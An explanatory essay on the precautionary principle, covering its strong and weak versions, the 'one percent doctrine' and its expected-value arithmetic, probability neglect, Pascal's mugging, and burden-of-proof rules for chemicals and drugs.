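# The strong precautionary principle, the one percent doctrine and the case against acting on the worst case

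## What makes a precautionary rule strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Legislators and treaty negotiators have written versions of it into environmental and health law since the 1970s. Governments have reasoned similarly about terrorism. The most famous example is the one percent doctrine, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, leaders should respond to a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack as if the attack were certain. Versions of the precautionary principle differ widely in how much they require. Some establish only that uncertainty doesn't justify waiting. The strong precautionary principle requires governments to restrict an activity on slight evidence of serious harm, and leaves it to the activity's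 proponents to prove it safe.

All these rules address choices in which an activity might cause a catastrophe, the evidence is poor, and better evidence may arrive only after the damage. Asbestos is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists it among the cases in which regulators disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proved the causal link, and in which proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Margot Wallström, then the European Union's environment commissioner, argued for acting sooner in a 2002 remark quoted in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006): "If you smell smoke, you don't wait until your house is burning down". But warning signs can be false alarms, and much of the dispute over precaution is about how much evidence of danger should prompt action, and what that action should be.

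### Harm, trigger and response

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three-part structure. The parts, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe them in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, are the harm that the rule covers, its trigger (the evidence or probability of harm at which the rule requires action) and its response (the action required once the trigger is met). Changing these parts can produce very different rules. For example, "Ban anything that might possibly cause irreversible harm" is much stricter than "Where there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, use a substitute if a feasible one exists."

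Two texts are the usual reference points. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries, including the United States, adopted by consensus. The other is a private statement with no legal force, which 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the full text.

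| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | any harm to human health or the environment |
| Trigger | a threat, without "full scientific certainty" | a threat, even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically" |
| Response | none; uncertainty may not serve "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" | "precautionary measures should be taken", and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |

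The triggers are nearly the same, but the responses differ. Rio's operative sentence prohibits only one excuse for inaction, scientific uncertainty. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all therefore acts "in perfect conformity" with it, so long as they do not cite that uncertainty as the justification. A government could cite expense or other priorities, or give no reason. Principle 15 does open by requiring states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, but only "according to their capabilities", and it gives the approach no content beyond the ban on that excuse.

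The Wingspread statement is an instruction to act. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Sachs (2011) describes the strong version of the principle as "an affirmative call to action" and the weak one as "phrased in the negative". Wingspread is also broader than the weak version, since the harm need not be serious. On the loosest reading, every risky activity raises a "threat of harm", even using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden. For this reason Sachs, who defends strong precaution, declines to adopt the Wingspread wording. His own definition covers only serious threats, and it presumes that these should be regulated unless the proponent of the activity shows that the risk is acceptable.

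Wingspread is much less definite about what anyone must do. A precautionary measure might mean abstaining from the activity, reducing the likelihood or size of the harm, or arranging in advance to repair it, and the statement doesn't specify which. Either a warning label or a ban would satisfy its wording. The declaration of the First European Seas at Risk Conference, quoted in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, is far stricter. Under it, if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

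A precautionary rule gets stronger as it covers lesser harms, as its threshold for action falls, as its response gets heavier, and as permission to act becomes a duty. Four versions set out by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, which Sunstein reproduces, show that these features can vary separately. In the weakest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. In the second, regulators hold an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. In the third, they impose the best available technology on any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. In the fourth, they prohibit the activity unless its supporters can show the same. The last two versions have the same threshold and burden of proof but differ in their response, so a factory that would have to install a filter under the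 third would have to close under the fourth.

### False alarms, missed dangers and worst cases

A rule that requires action on thin evidence will sometimes require action against a danger that does not exist, which is a false alarm, or false positive. Failing to act against a real danger is a missed danger, or false negative. Stern and Wiener point out that policies which make missed dangers rarer generally make false alarms more common. On poor evidence, harmful and harmless activities look partly alike, so a lower threshold for action catches more of both. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the worry is that there may not be enough.

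Scientists normally try harder to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real effects, because a false finding, once accepted, distorts later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers of precaution want regulators to do the opposite, since wrongly believing a dangerous substance to be safe can be disastrous. Neither preference is more rational in general, because the better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

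Suppose a fire alarm sounds at three in the morning and a resident must decide whether to go down to the street. She could go down because of burnt toast (a false alarm) or stay in bed during a fire (a missed danger). If she knows that one alarm in a thousand means a real fire, she faces what decision theorists call risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. She can calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a cold half-hour outside counts as a loss of 1, death in a fire counts as a loss of 100,000, and staying in a real fire is fatal. Staying then loses 100 on average and leaving loses 1, so she should leave.

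If she moved in yesterday and has no idea how often the alarm is right, she faces uncertainty, meaning that she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. She therefore can't compute an expected value. She could instead use maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cold half-hour is better than death, so under maximin she should also go outside. The same would be true if a million alarms rang for every fire, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. If the stairs are icy, though, she could die in a fall on the way out. This is a countervailing risk, a new or increased risk caused by the action taken against the first one. Once she counts it, leaving and staying both have death as their worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours either.

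The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what can be lost by ignoring probabilities. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on how the world turns out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the better state has a probability of 0.99, the first option has an expected value of 6.99 and the second has one of 14.90. Choosing by the worst case gives up more than half the expected benefit to avoid a one-point loss that will almost certainly not occur. Defenders of maximin accept this and confine the rule to special conditions, one of which is that nobody has usable probabilities.

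Maximin does not always favour intervention either. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might do nothing, and in every case it would harm the land animals that drink there. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17, while the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. A rival rule, minimax regret, measures how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Treating the lake can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favours treatment. Philosophers have proposed both rules as the formal core of the precautionary principle, and the advice to be cautious does not settle which one to use.

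In a harder case, which decision theorists call ignorance, nobody can list the possible outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, discusses work by Andy Stirling and David Gee, who hold that precaution matters most in this case and give the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons as an example. Maximin doesn't help there either, because it can only compare outcomes that somebody has already thought of.

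### From German policy to European law

The idea entered government through West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from the German word for foresight or provision. Sunstein traces what appears to be its first international recognition to the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982. Under the charter, where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood", "the activities should not proceed". In 1987 ministers of the countries around the North Sea agreed that protecting it from the most dangerous substances might require action before there was absolutely clear evidence of a causal link. The version that states accepted at Rio in 1992 was much weaker than the charter's, and the UN climate convention adopted similar wording to Rio's that year. Sachs cites research by the legal scholar John Applegate that documents progressively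 softer interpretations of the principle from the early 1990s on.

The principle then received its most prominent legal recognition in European Union law. The treaty provides that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" but does not define the term. In February 2000, the European Commission published a moderate interpretation, under which precautions should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, consistent with existing measures, and preceded by an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, finds most of this sensible.

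The United States has never adopted the principle as a general basis for regulation, though its Clean Air Act requires air-quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". Official doctrine is a poor guide to how cautious a government is in practice. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

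### Acts, procedures and beliefs

People who argue about the precautionary principle often mean different things by it. Boyer-Kassem distinguishes three roles it can play. One is as a rule for choosing acts, which might require regulators to restrict or phase out an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way it could lead to catastrophe.

As a requirement on procedure, the precautionary principle limits how people may reach a decision. The Rio Declaration fits this description best. The philosopher of science Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, illustrates this with the limit on arsenic in drinking water. The idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction does not by itself determine whether a regulator should choose 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, but it does count against any method of choosing that stalls whenever the science is uncertain. The Wingspread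 Statement also has procedural clauses, which require the process to be open and democratic, include the people affected, and examine all the alternatives, including no action.

As a guide to belief, the principle affects how much evidence of safety to demand. Toxicologists often divide the dose found acceptable in animals by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people. John Harris and Søren Holm object that discounting evidence in only one direction will distort our beliefs in the long run. A common answer is that the factor of 100 is a working assumption regulators use until they have better information, not a claim about the substance itself.

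Some criticisms apply to only some uses of the principle. Martin Peterson has argued formally that the principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing acts, but he allows that it may still guide beliefs or constrain procedures.

### The critics' dilemma

Steel calls the most common complaint against the principle "the dilemma objection". On this objection, the weak version of the principle, that uncertainty does not justify inaction, is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. People wear seat belts, for example, on journeys that will almost surely end safely. The strong version demands precaution against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard. It is incoherent because regulations carry hazards of their own, so the principle would often forbid the steps it recommends. Sunstein makes both criticisms, calling the weak version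 "a truism" and saying the strong one "leads in no direction at all".

Both halves of this argument have been challenged. Sunstein grants that the truism is still worth stating, and cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that, until we are sure global warming is really a problem, we should take no steps that would have economic costs. Sachs replies that American law already applies strong precaution in some areas. Drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine, and this requirement has not caused paralysis.

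Sunstein and Sachs disagree partly because they define the rule's three parts differently. Sunstein attacks a rule with a presumption in favour of stringent controls once a risk passes a minimal test of plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. Sachs defends a rule that applies to serious threats supported by credible evidence, allows responses as mild as a warning, and lets the proponent of an activity go ahead after showing that the risk is acceptable.

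## How small a probability is enough: the one percent doctrine and its arithmetic

Strong precautionary rules for chemicals and factories usually describe their trigger in words, such as "slight evidence" or "a small amount of doubt". The one percent doctrine uses a number, which makes it possible to calculate how much the doctrine would have a government spend or risk, and to compare that with what the danger would justify.

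### The briefing of November 2001

Suskind told the story in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. The CIA had learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. In the passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney considers the possibility that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to make a nuclear bomb. Even if the chance of this is only 1 percent, he says, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He adds that it is "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

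The public knows these words only through Suskind's sources. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said that more than a hundred people across the government had cooperated with the book, but he declined to discuss who had told him what. His versions of the remark differ in scope. In the book, Cheney is talking about one specific suspicion. In the interview, Suskind has Cheney apply the rule to any 1 percent chance that terrorists have received weapons of mass destruction. When he sums up the rule in the book, Suskind extends it to a 1 percent chance of "the unimaginable coming true". The general doctrine is therefore partly Suskind's interpretation of a remark about a particular threat. But he reports that officials themselves called it "the 1% rule" and "the Cheney doctrine", and that it shaped American policy for years, including on Iraq.

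### Two readings of the rule

On a modest reading, Cheney's remark means that a small chance of enormous harm can deserve a large response, which few students of risk would dispute. In Suskind's account to The American Prospect, Cheney had said during the briefing that the government needed a different way of thinking about "a low probability, high impact event". "Preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard of proof in American civil trials, requires that a claim be more likely true than false. Someone who waits for evidence of a nuclear plot to meet that standard before acting may well wait too long. Stern and Wiener similarly say that a low probability does not by itself justify neglecting a severe risk.

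Read literally, the remark makes probability irrelevant once it reaches 1 percent, so a government would respond to a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as it would to one with a 99 percent chance. Suskind reads it this way, and the phrase "as a certainty" supports him. He says the remark separated analysis from action.

Intelligence analysts have a different job under each reading. If the response should grow with the probability, officials need the best estimate of it. If every chance above 1 percent calls for the same response, analysts need only establish that the chance is at least that high, a possibility that is very hard to rule out when the suspects are secretive. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a blog post from July 2006, points out that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, so a government with this threshold could act whenever it liked.

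### The threshold probability

Stern and Wiener recommend comparing the risk that a measure removes with the measure's cost and the new risks it creates. A little algebra turns this comparison into a probability.

Suppose an attack would cause a loss L and has a probability p. If nobody does anything, the expected loss is p × L. A measure that removes a share e of the risk reduces the expected loss by p × e × L. The measure costs C and creates countervailing risks with an expected harm of K. With all of these in the same unit, such as lives or dollars, acting has the better expected outcome when

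p × e × L > C + K

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold probability, p*, above which it is better to act:

p* = (C + K) / (e × L)

The threshold falls when the possible loss is larger or the measure more effective, and rises when the measure is more expensive or more dangerous, so no single percentage suits every threat and response. Checking a suspicious cargo might be worthwhile at odds of one in 100,000, while a war against the country that sent it might not be worthwhile even at one in two. Waiting for a preponderance of evidence would be right only for a measure whose costs and risks came to half of e × L, so Cheney had good reason to reject that standard for cheap precautions. If C + K is greater than e × L, the threshold is above 1, and the measure would do more harm than good even if the threat were certain. Stern and Wiener criticise the public debates about Iraq and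 climate change because most people asked only whether the danger was real, which is not enough to decide whether intervention is justified.

Treating a danger as certain means replacing p with 1, so the test becomes e × L > C + K. If the true probability is 0.01, the measure is worth at most 0.01 × e × L, and a government following the literal doctrine would accept costs up to 100 times too high. It would wrongly accept measures that cost more than a hundredth of e × L but less than all of it, which include most of the drastic things a government might do. Measures that cost less, such as questioning the Pakistani scientists, pass both tests, and those that cost more fail both.

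Stern and Wiener consider an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and would kill 500,000 people, an expected toll of 5,000 deaths a year. A measure that halved this risk for one year would prevent 2,500 expected deaths, so it would be worth taking if its costs and side effects were equivalent to fewer than 2,500 deaths. Under the doctrine, the limit would be 250,000. The table shows how the gap narrows as the attack becomes more likely.

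| Chance of the attack in a year | Highest cost worth accepting, in deaths | Highest cost under the doctrine, in deaths | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 250,000 | 100 times |
| 10% | 25,000 | 250,000 | 10 times |
| 50% | 125,000 | 250,000 | 2 times |
| 100% | 250,000 | 250,000 | none |

Stern and Wiener report cost estimates for the Iraq war that value an American life at $6.5 million. At that value, the measure would be worth about $16 billion for the year, but the doctrine would let the government spend about $1.6 trillion on it, roughly three times what the United States budgeted for defence and homeland security together in 2004.

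Several things could raise the amount worth paying, including a longer time horizon. If the chance of attack stays at 1 percent a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack is almost 10 percent over ten years and about 50 percent over seventy. A measure that halved the risk for ten years would prevent about 25,000 expected deaths, compared with 2,500 for one year. This is a strong argument for taking small annual risks seriously, but it still depends on multiplying the harm by its probability.

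People may also care more about deaths that come all at once. Stern and Wiener note that the roughly 3,000 deaths on September 11 upset people more than some 40,000 deaths in separate car accidents. They would add a "catastrophe premium" to the expected loss, and suggest that a 1 percent chance of 500,000 deaths in one attack might be worse than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even 50,000. The larger number implies a premium of ten. To justify treating 1 percent as certainty, the premium would have to be 100, so that one attack killing 500,000 people counted as much as 50 million separate deaths.

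The one percent in Cheney's remark was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, not the chance that a bomb would go off. Suppose that, with their help, al-Qaeda had a 10 percent chance of obtaining a working weapon and, if it obtained one, a 50 percent chance of detonating it in a city. The probability of an explosion would be 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Treating the scientists' help as certain raises this to one in 20, which still overstates the danger by a factor of 100.

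Nobody in November 2001 could have known that the chance was 1 percent rather than a tenth of that or ten times as much. But officials often don't need an exact probability to apply a threshold. If a measure is worth taking at one chance in 10,000, and every credible estimate lies between one in 1,000 and one in 20, they can act at once. If it's worth taking only above one chance in 50, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and better evidence could change the decision. Analysis is most valuable in these cases, which often involve expensive and dangerous measures, so setting it aside, as the literal doctrine allows, does the most damage there.

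### Probability neglect

Psychologists have found ordinary people reasoning in a similar way. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) is named for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is, especially when the outcome arouses strong emotions. Sunstein writes that it is not fully rational to treat a 1 percent chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99 percent chance.

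His clearest evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. Some participants risked losing $20, and others risked a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance, which is close to what expected value would suggest. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so people would pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of it and not much more when it was almost certain.

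In the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee tested the idea with something pleasant, asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss. When there was only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments with large samples, ran the same comparison with 7,218 people and did not reproduce the result. In the repeat, 51 percent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the electric shock experiment, but its result weakens the claim that emotion makes people ignore probabilities.

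The evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities is broader and does not depend on emotion. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of these risks, so many may have had no way to judge whether it was large. But similar results appear when people see the numbers side by side. In one study of road injuries, people would pay only 20 percent more for a safety improvement that was three times as large. These were survey answers, and Sunstein expects people to do better when they pay real money and have experience of the risk. He cites a study suggesting that frequent flyers would pay less than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster.

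Vivid descriptions can still change how people value a risk. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Students who had read an emotional account of the disease would pay four times as much as the others, according to Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011). Among students who had read the emotional account, a risk ten times larger did not change the amount.

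*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists exploit probability neglect, creating fear out of proportion to the harm they are likely to do. Stern and Wiener add that people tend to underestimate rare catastrophes until one happens, and to overestimate them afterwards. This suggests that a frightened public will find it hard to notice when a policy no longer takes probability into account. It doesn't prove that Cheney himself succumbed to probability neglect, since he was proposing a deliberate policy.

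Sunstein thinks that if reassurance fails, a government may be justified in acting partly to reduce public fear, provided that the benefit is worth the cost. Fear is unpleasant in itself, and it leads people to take wasteful precautions of their own. In the threshold formula, the reduction in fear would count as a side benefit of the measure and be subtracted from C + K.

He also allows that maximin might be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities, so a defender of Cheney could say that "1 percent" just meant "we have no idea". But maximin doesn't favour a drastic response that could itself end in catastrophe, as with the icy stairs.

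### Risks too small to count

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as if it were zero. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below some level of probability, but far more than the expected loss to insure against one above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or one in four million, and ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt.

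Regulators sometimes deliberately ignore risks whose probability falls below a set level, called a de minimis threshold. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. American agencies have often used a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as the threshold. In a 1980 case about the industrial chemical benzene, a plurality of the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant" risk before regulating. Its opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

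There are good practical reasons for such thresholds. Agencies have limited time, estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable, and without a minimum anyone could demand action by describing a remote possibility. Sunstein thinks it can be sensible for an individual to treat a very low risk as zero. But he points out that a risk of one in 500,000, which one person might reasonably ignore, deserves a government's attention if 200 million people face it, because the expected number of victims is 400.

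More seriously, splitting one risk into many small ones can bring each below the threshold. Someone who makes two car trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips. If each trip carries a one in four million chance of death, the lifetime risk is about 1 percent. The risk of each trip looks negligible, but a driver who ignores it every time has ignored a lifetime risk equal to the one Cheney wanted to treat as certain. Similarly, a company whose factory emits a thousand substances, each with a cancer risk just under one in a million, could argue that each risk is too small to regulate, even though together they could give a person living nearby a risk of almost one in a thousand.

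A regulator could apply the threshold to the total risk instead, but would then have to decide whether to add up the risks from one factory, from all the factories in a town, or from everything a person breathes in a lifetime. The same emissions could be negligible in one total and significant in another. Expected value calculations avoid this problem because a thousand one-in-a-million risks of a death add up to the same expected harm however they are grouped. De minimis thresholds therefore work better as a way to save time than as a claim that small risks don't matter.

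Whether terrorism is too small a risk to worry about depends largely on how likely one thinks an attack far worse than any so far would be. Mueller and Stewart (2010), in *Hardly Existential*, applied criteria that regulators in several countries use for other hazards and concluded that the risk from terrorism was low enough to count as "acceptable". But Stern and Wiener's hypothetical attack, with 5,000 expected deaths a year among about 300 million Americans, would give each of them an annual risk of about one in 60,000, far above a one-in-a-million lifetime threshold.

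### Pascal's mugging

In expected-value reasoning without a minimum probability, the threshold probability falls as the possible loss grows, and it can fall almost to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dramatised this problem in "Pascal's Mugging", a short 2009 dialogue that took up an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

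In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal the next day. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth about as much to him as one happy day of life. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Multiplied by the probability, the offer is worth 100 days, and Pascal would give up the equivalent of about one. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic. The mugger could have offset a probability a thousand times smaller by promising a thousand times as many days.

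Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about why. One proposal is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Beyond some point, larger promises would then add almost no value, but neither would saving more real lives, and a catastrophe that killed a trillion people might count as hardly worse than one that killed a billion. Another proposal is that larger promises deserve less belief. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, raising the offer doesn't help the mugger, but it's hard to show that probabilities must always fall this fast. A third is to ignore extremely small probabilities, which brings back the problem of splitting. Pascal could also consider countervailing risks. Some other stranger with magical powers might reward him for refusing, and he has no evidence that this is any less likely.

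At a probability of 1 percent, nuclear terrorism is a hundred trillion times more likely than the mugger's story, and officials could gather evidence about it by questioning the scientists or tracing nuclear material. Pascal goes wrong by multiplying an enormous benefit by a tiny probability, whereas an official who follows the literal doctrine doesn't multiply by the probability at all. A government can reject the doctrine and still spend heavily on preventing nuclear terrorism.

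### The doctrine applied to climate change

Others soon applied the doctrine in ways Cheney had not intended. In December 2009 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman applied it to global warming in "Going Cheney on Climate". Friedman wrote that he buys insurance when a problem has even a 1 percent chance of occurring and would be irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He argued that if the United States built a clean-energy economy and climate change turned out to be a hoax, Americans would pay more for energy for a time but end up with cleaner power and less dependence on oil from dictatorships.

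Friedman's argument is much closer to the modest reading than to the literal one. Insurance costs only a fraction of what it protects. A family whose $300,000 house has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year might pay $3,000 a year or somewhat more to insure it, but would be willing to pay up to $300,000 if they treated the fire as a certainty. Friedman also relies on benefits that the policy would bring even if the danger were imaginary. Subtracting these benefits from C + K lowers the threshold probability. If they exceed the costs, the policy is worth adopting whatever the chance of catastrophe, and the argument doesn't depend on the 1 percent.

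In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein examined why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but done little about climate change, although both threatened catastrophe. He attributed part of the difference to how Americans saw the costs and benefits. They expected action against terrorism to protect them soon at an acceptable cost, but expected action on climate change to be expensive and to help mostly other people, later. Probability neglect and the memory of September 11 strengthened the contrast, since terrorism, unlike climate change, had produced a vivid disaster with identifiable villains.

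Politicians were also inconsistent about precaution. Stern and Wiener observe that the American right tended to favour it in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left did the reverse. President George W. Bush's administration argued for acting against terrorists before the evidence was complete, but Bush had cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about climate change when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions.

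Applying the literal doctrine consistently would be very expensive, because terrorism and climate change are only two of the catastrophes to which someone might assign a 1 percent chance. If a government faced a hundred independent threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real, and treated every one as certain, it would pay for a hundred full responses. On average only one of the threats would be real, and there would be a more than one-in-three chance that none were.

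## Who has to prove what

The formula for the threshold probability needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, but for many hazards nobody has done the research needed to make one. By 2011 about 84,000 chemicals had entered commerce in the United States, but Sachs reports that basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of them. Whether companies may sell the others depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under an ordinary burden, a company may sell a chemical until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. If the burden is reversed, sales are banned or restricted until the company shows that the risk is acceptable.

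### Four settings

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to gather evidence and put it forward, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince whoever decides. The party that bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Before either burden can work in practice, legislators have to decide what happens by default while evidence is missing, who must produce evidence, what standard it must meet, and who judges whether it does.

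Suppose a company has invented a softener for plastic food containers and nobody has tested whether it is toxic. Each row of the table changes one setting, but in every row there is still no evidence about the softener's health effects.

| Setting | A choice that favours sale | A choice that favours restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The softener goes on sale | The softener stays off the market |
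| Who produces evidence | The agency, which adds the softener to its list of substances to test | The company, which pays for tests or drops the product |
| Standard | "No known evidence of harm", which an empty file meets | "Passed a two-year feeding study", which an empty file does not meet |
| Who judges | The company's scientists, who are satisfied that a similar softener has caused no trouble | The agency's reviewers, who want tests on this softener |

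The settings also interact. If the agency must do the testing, can test ten substances a year and has 200 ahead of the softener, it won't get to the softener for twenty years. People will eat from the containers all that time if sale is allowed by default, and if it is prohibited, the company will lose twenty years of sales because the agency has a small budget. Making the company pay for the tests shortens the wait, though officials still have to read the results.

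American drug law shows how much the default matters. Before 1962, an application to sell a new drug counted as approved unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order against it. Since then, a new drug has had to stay off the market until the FDA approves it. If the agency never acts on an application, the drug goes on sale under the old rule but stays off the market under the new one.

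Advocates of strong precaution have said little about who should judge. Sachs points out that the Wingspread Statement doesn't identify anyone, and that the Lowell Statement, a similar declaration from 2001, calls for "independent review" without naming a reviewer. This is a serious gap because a company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result.

### Sachs's defence

Sachs argues first that a reversed burden of proof gives companies a reason to do research. Without one, a manufacturer avoids finding out whether its product is toxic because bad results would invite regulation and lawsuits, a practice the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "strategic ignorance."

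Some invented figures show why. Suppose the softener would earn $50 million, tests would cost $1 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that they would reveal a danger serious enough to end sales. Testing is then worth an average of 0.9 × 50 − 1, or $44 million, to the company, whoever bears the burden of proof. Not testing is worth $50 million if the regulator bears the burden, because the softener stays on sale, and nothing if the company bears it, because the softener can't be sold. The threat of lawsuits might give the company a reason to test even when the regulator bears the burden, but Sachs thinks it more often discourages testing. Diseases caused by chemicals can take decades to appear, victims struggle to prove what made them ill, and a company's own studies could become evidence against it.

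His main evidence is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bore the burden of proof. The agency needed substantial information about a chemical's risks before it could order a company to test the chemical, and each order took two to ten years. By 2009 it had ordered tests on only about 200 chemicals. Companies had to notify the agency of new chemicals but did not have to test them, and only 15 percent of the notices contained any health and safety information. More than 60,000 older chemicals were exempt from routine testing.

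Restricting a chemical was harder still, because the EPA had to prove "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of milder measures. In 35 years the EPA restricted five chemicals under this part of the law. These figures describe the act before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

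Sachs also argues that the burden of proof belongs with the manufacturer, which decides what goes into the product, knows how customers use it, and can pay for research out of the profits. He adds the moral argument that those who impose a risk on other people for gain owe them a justification.

His third argument is that the company can rebut the presumption in favour of regulation. In his proposed chemicals law, the burden would shift only for substances that met a trigger, such as causing cancer in laboratory tests or turning up widely in people's blood. The manufacturer could then keep its product on the market by showing that the actual risk was not substantial, that limits on exposure would control it, or that the benefits outweighed it. Sachs calls these "regulatory offramps". If the softener harmed rats at high doses, for example, the company might show that it stays sealed in the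 plastic and never reaches the food. The third offramp lets regulators consider what people would lose without the product, which partly answers Sunstein's charge that the principle is paralysing.

Sachs would reverse the burden of proof only for serious threats that milder measures cannot handle, especially threats to people who never agreed to the risk. Earthquakes, epidemics and old waste sites have no proponent who could bear the burden. For chainsaws and skydiving, he thinks lawsuits and insurance work well enough. Reviewing evidence also takes expensive specialists, and an agency without enough of them may approve almost anything. He gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, whose lax oversight contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

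### Drugs, pesticides and REACH

Drug approval is the strictest of the working systems. A company must run clinical trials to convince the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, and selling the drug without approval is a crime. Critics have claimed that strong precaution would have kept antibiotics off the market. Sachs replies that companies have developed antibiotics since the 1940s under this kind of review, and that the American drug industry is the most innovative in the world. This shows that a great deal of innovation can happen under a reversed burden of proof. But the first two decades of antibiotics came under an older rule, which treated a drug as approved if the FDA did not respond, and nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed because trials cost too much. The FDA has since created three faster routes for important new medicines, partly in response to complaints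 about delay.

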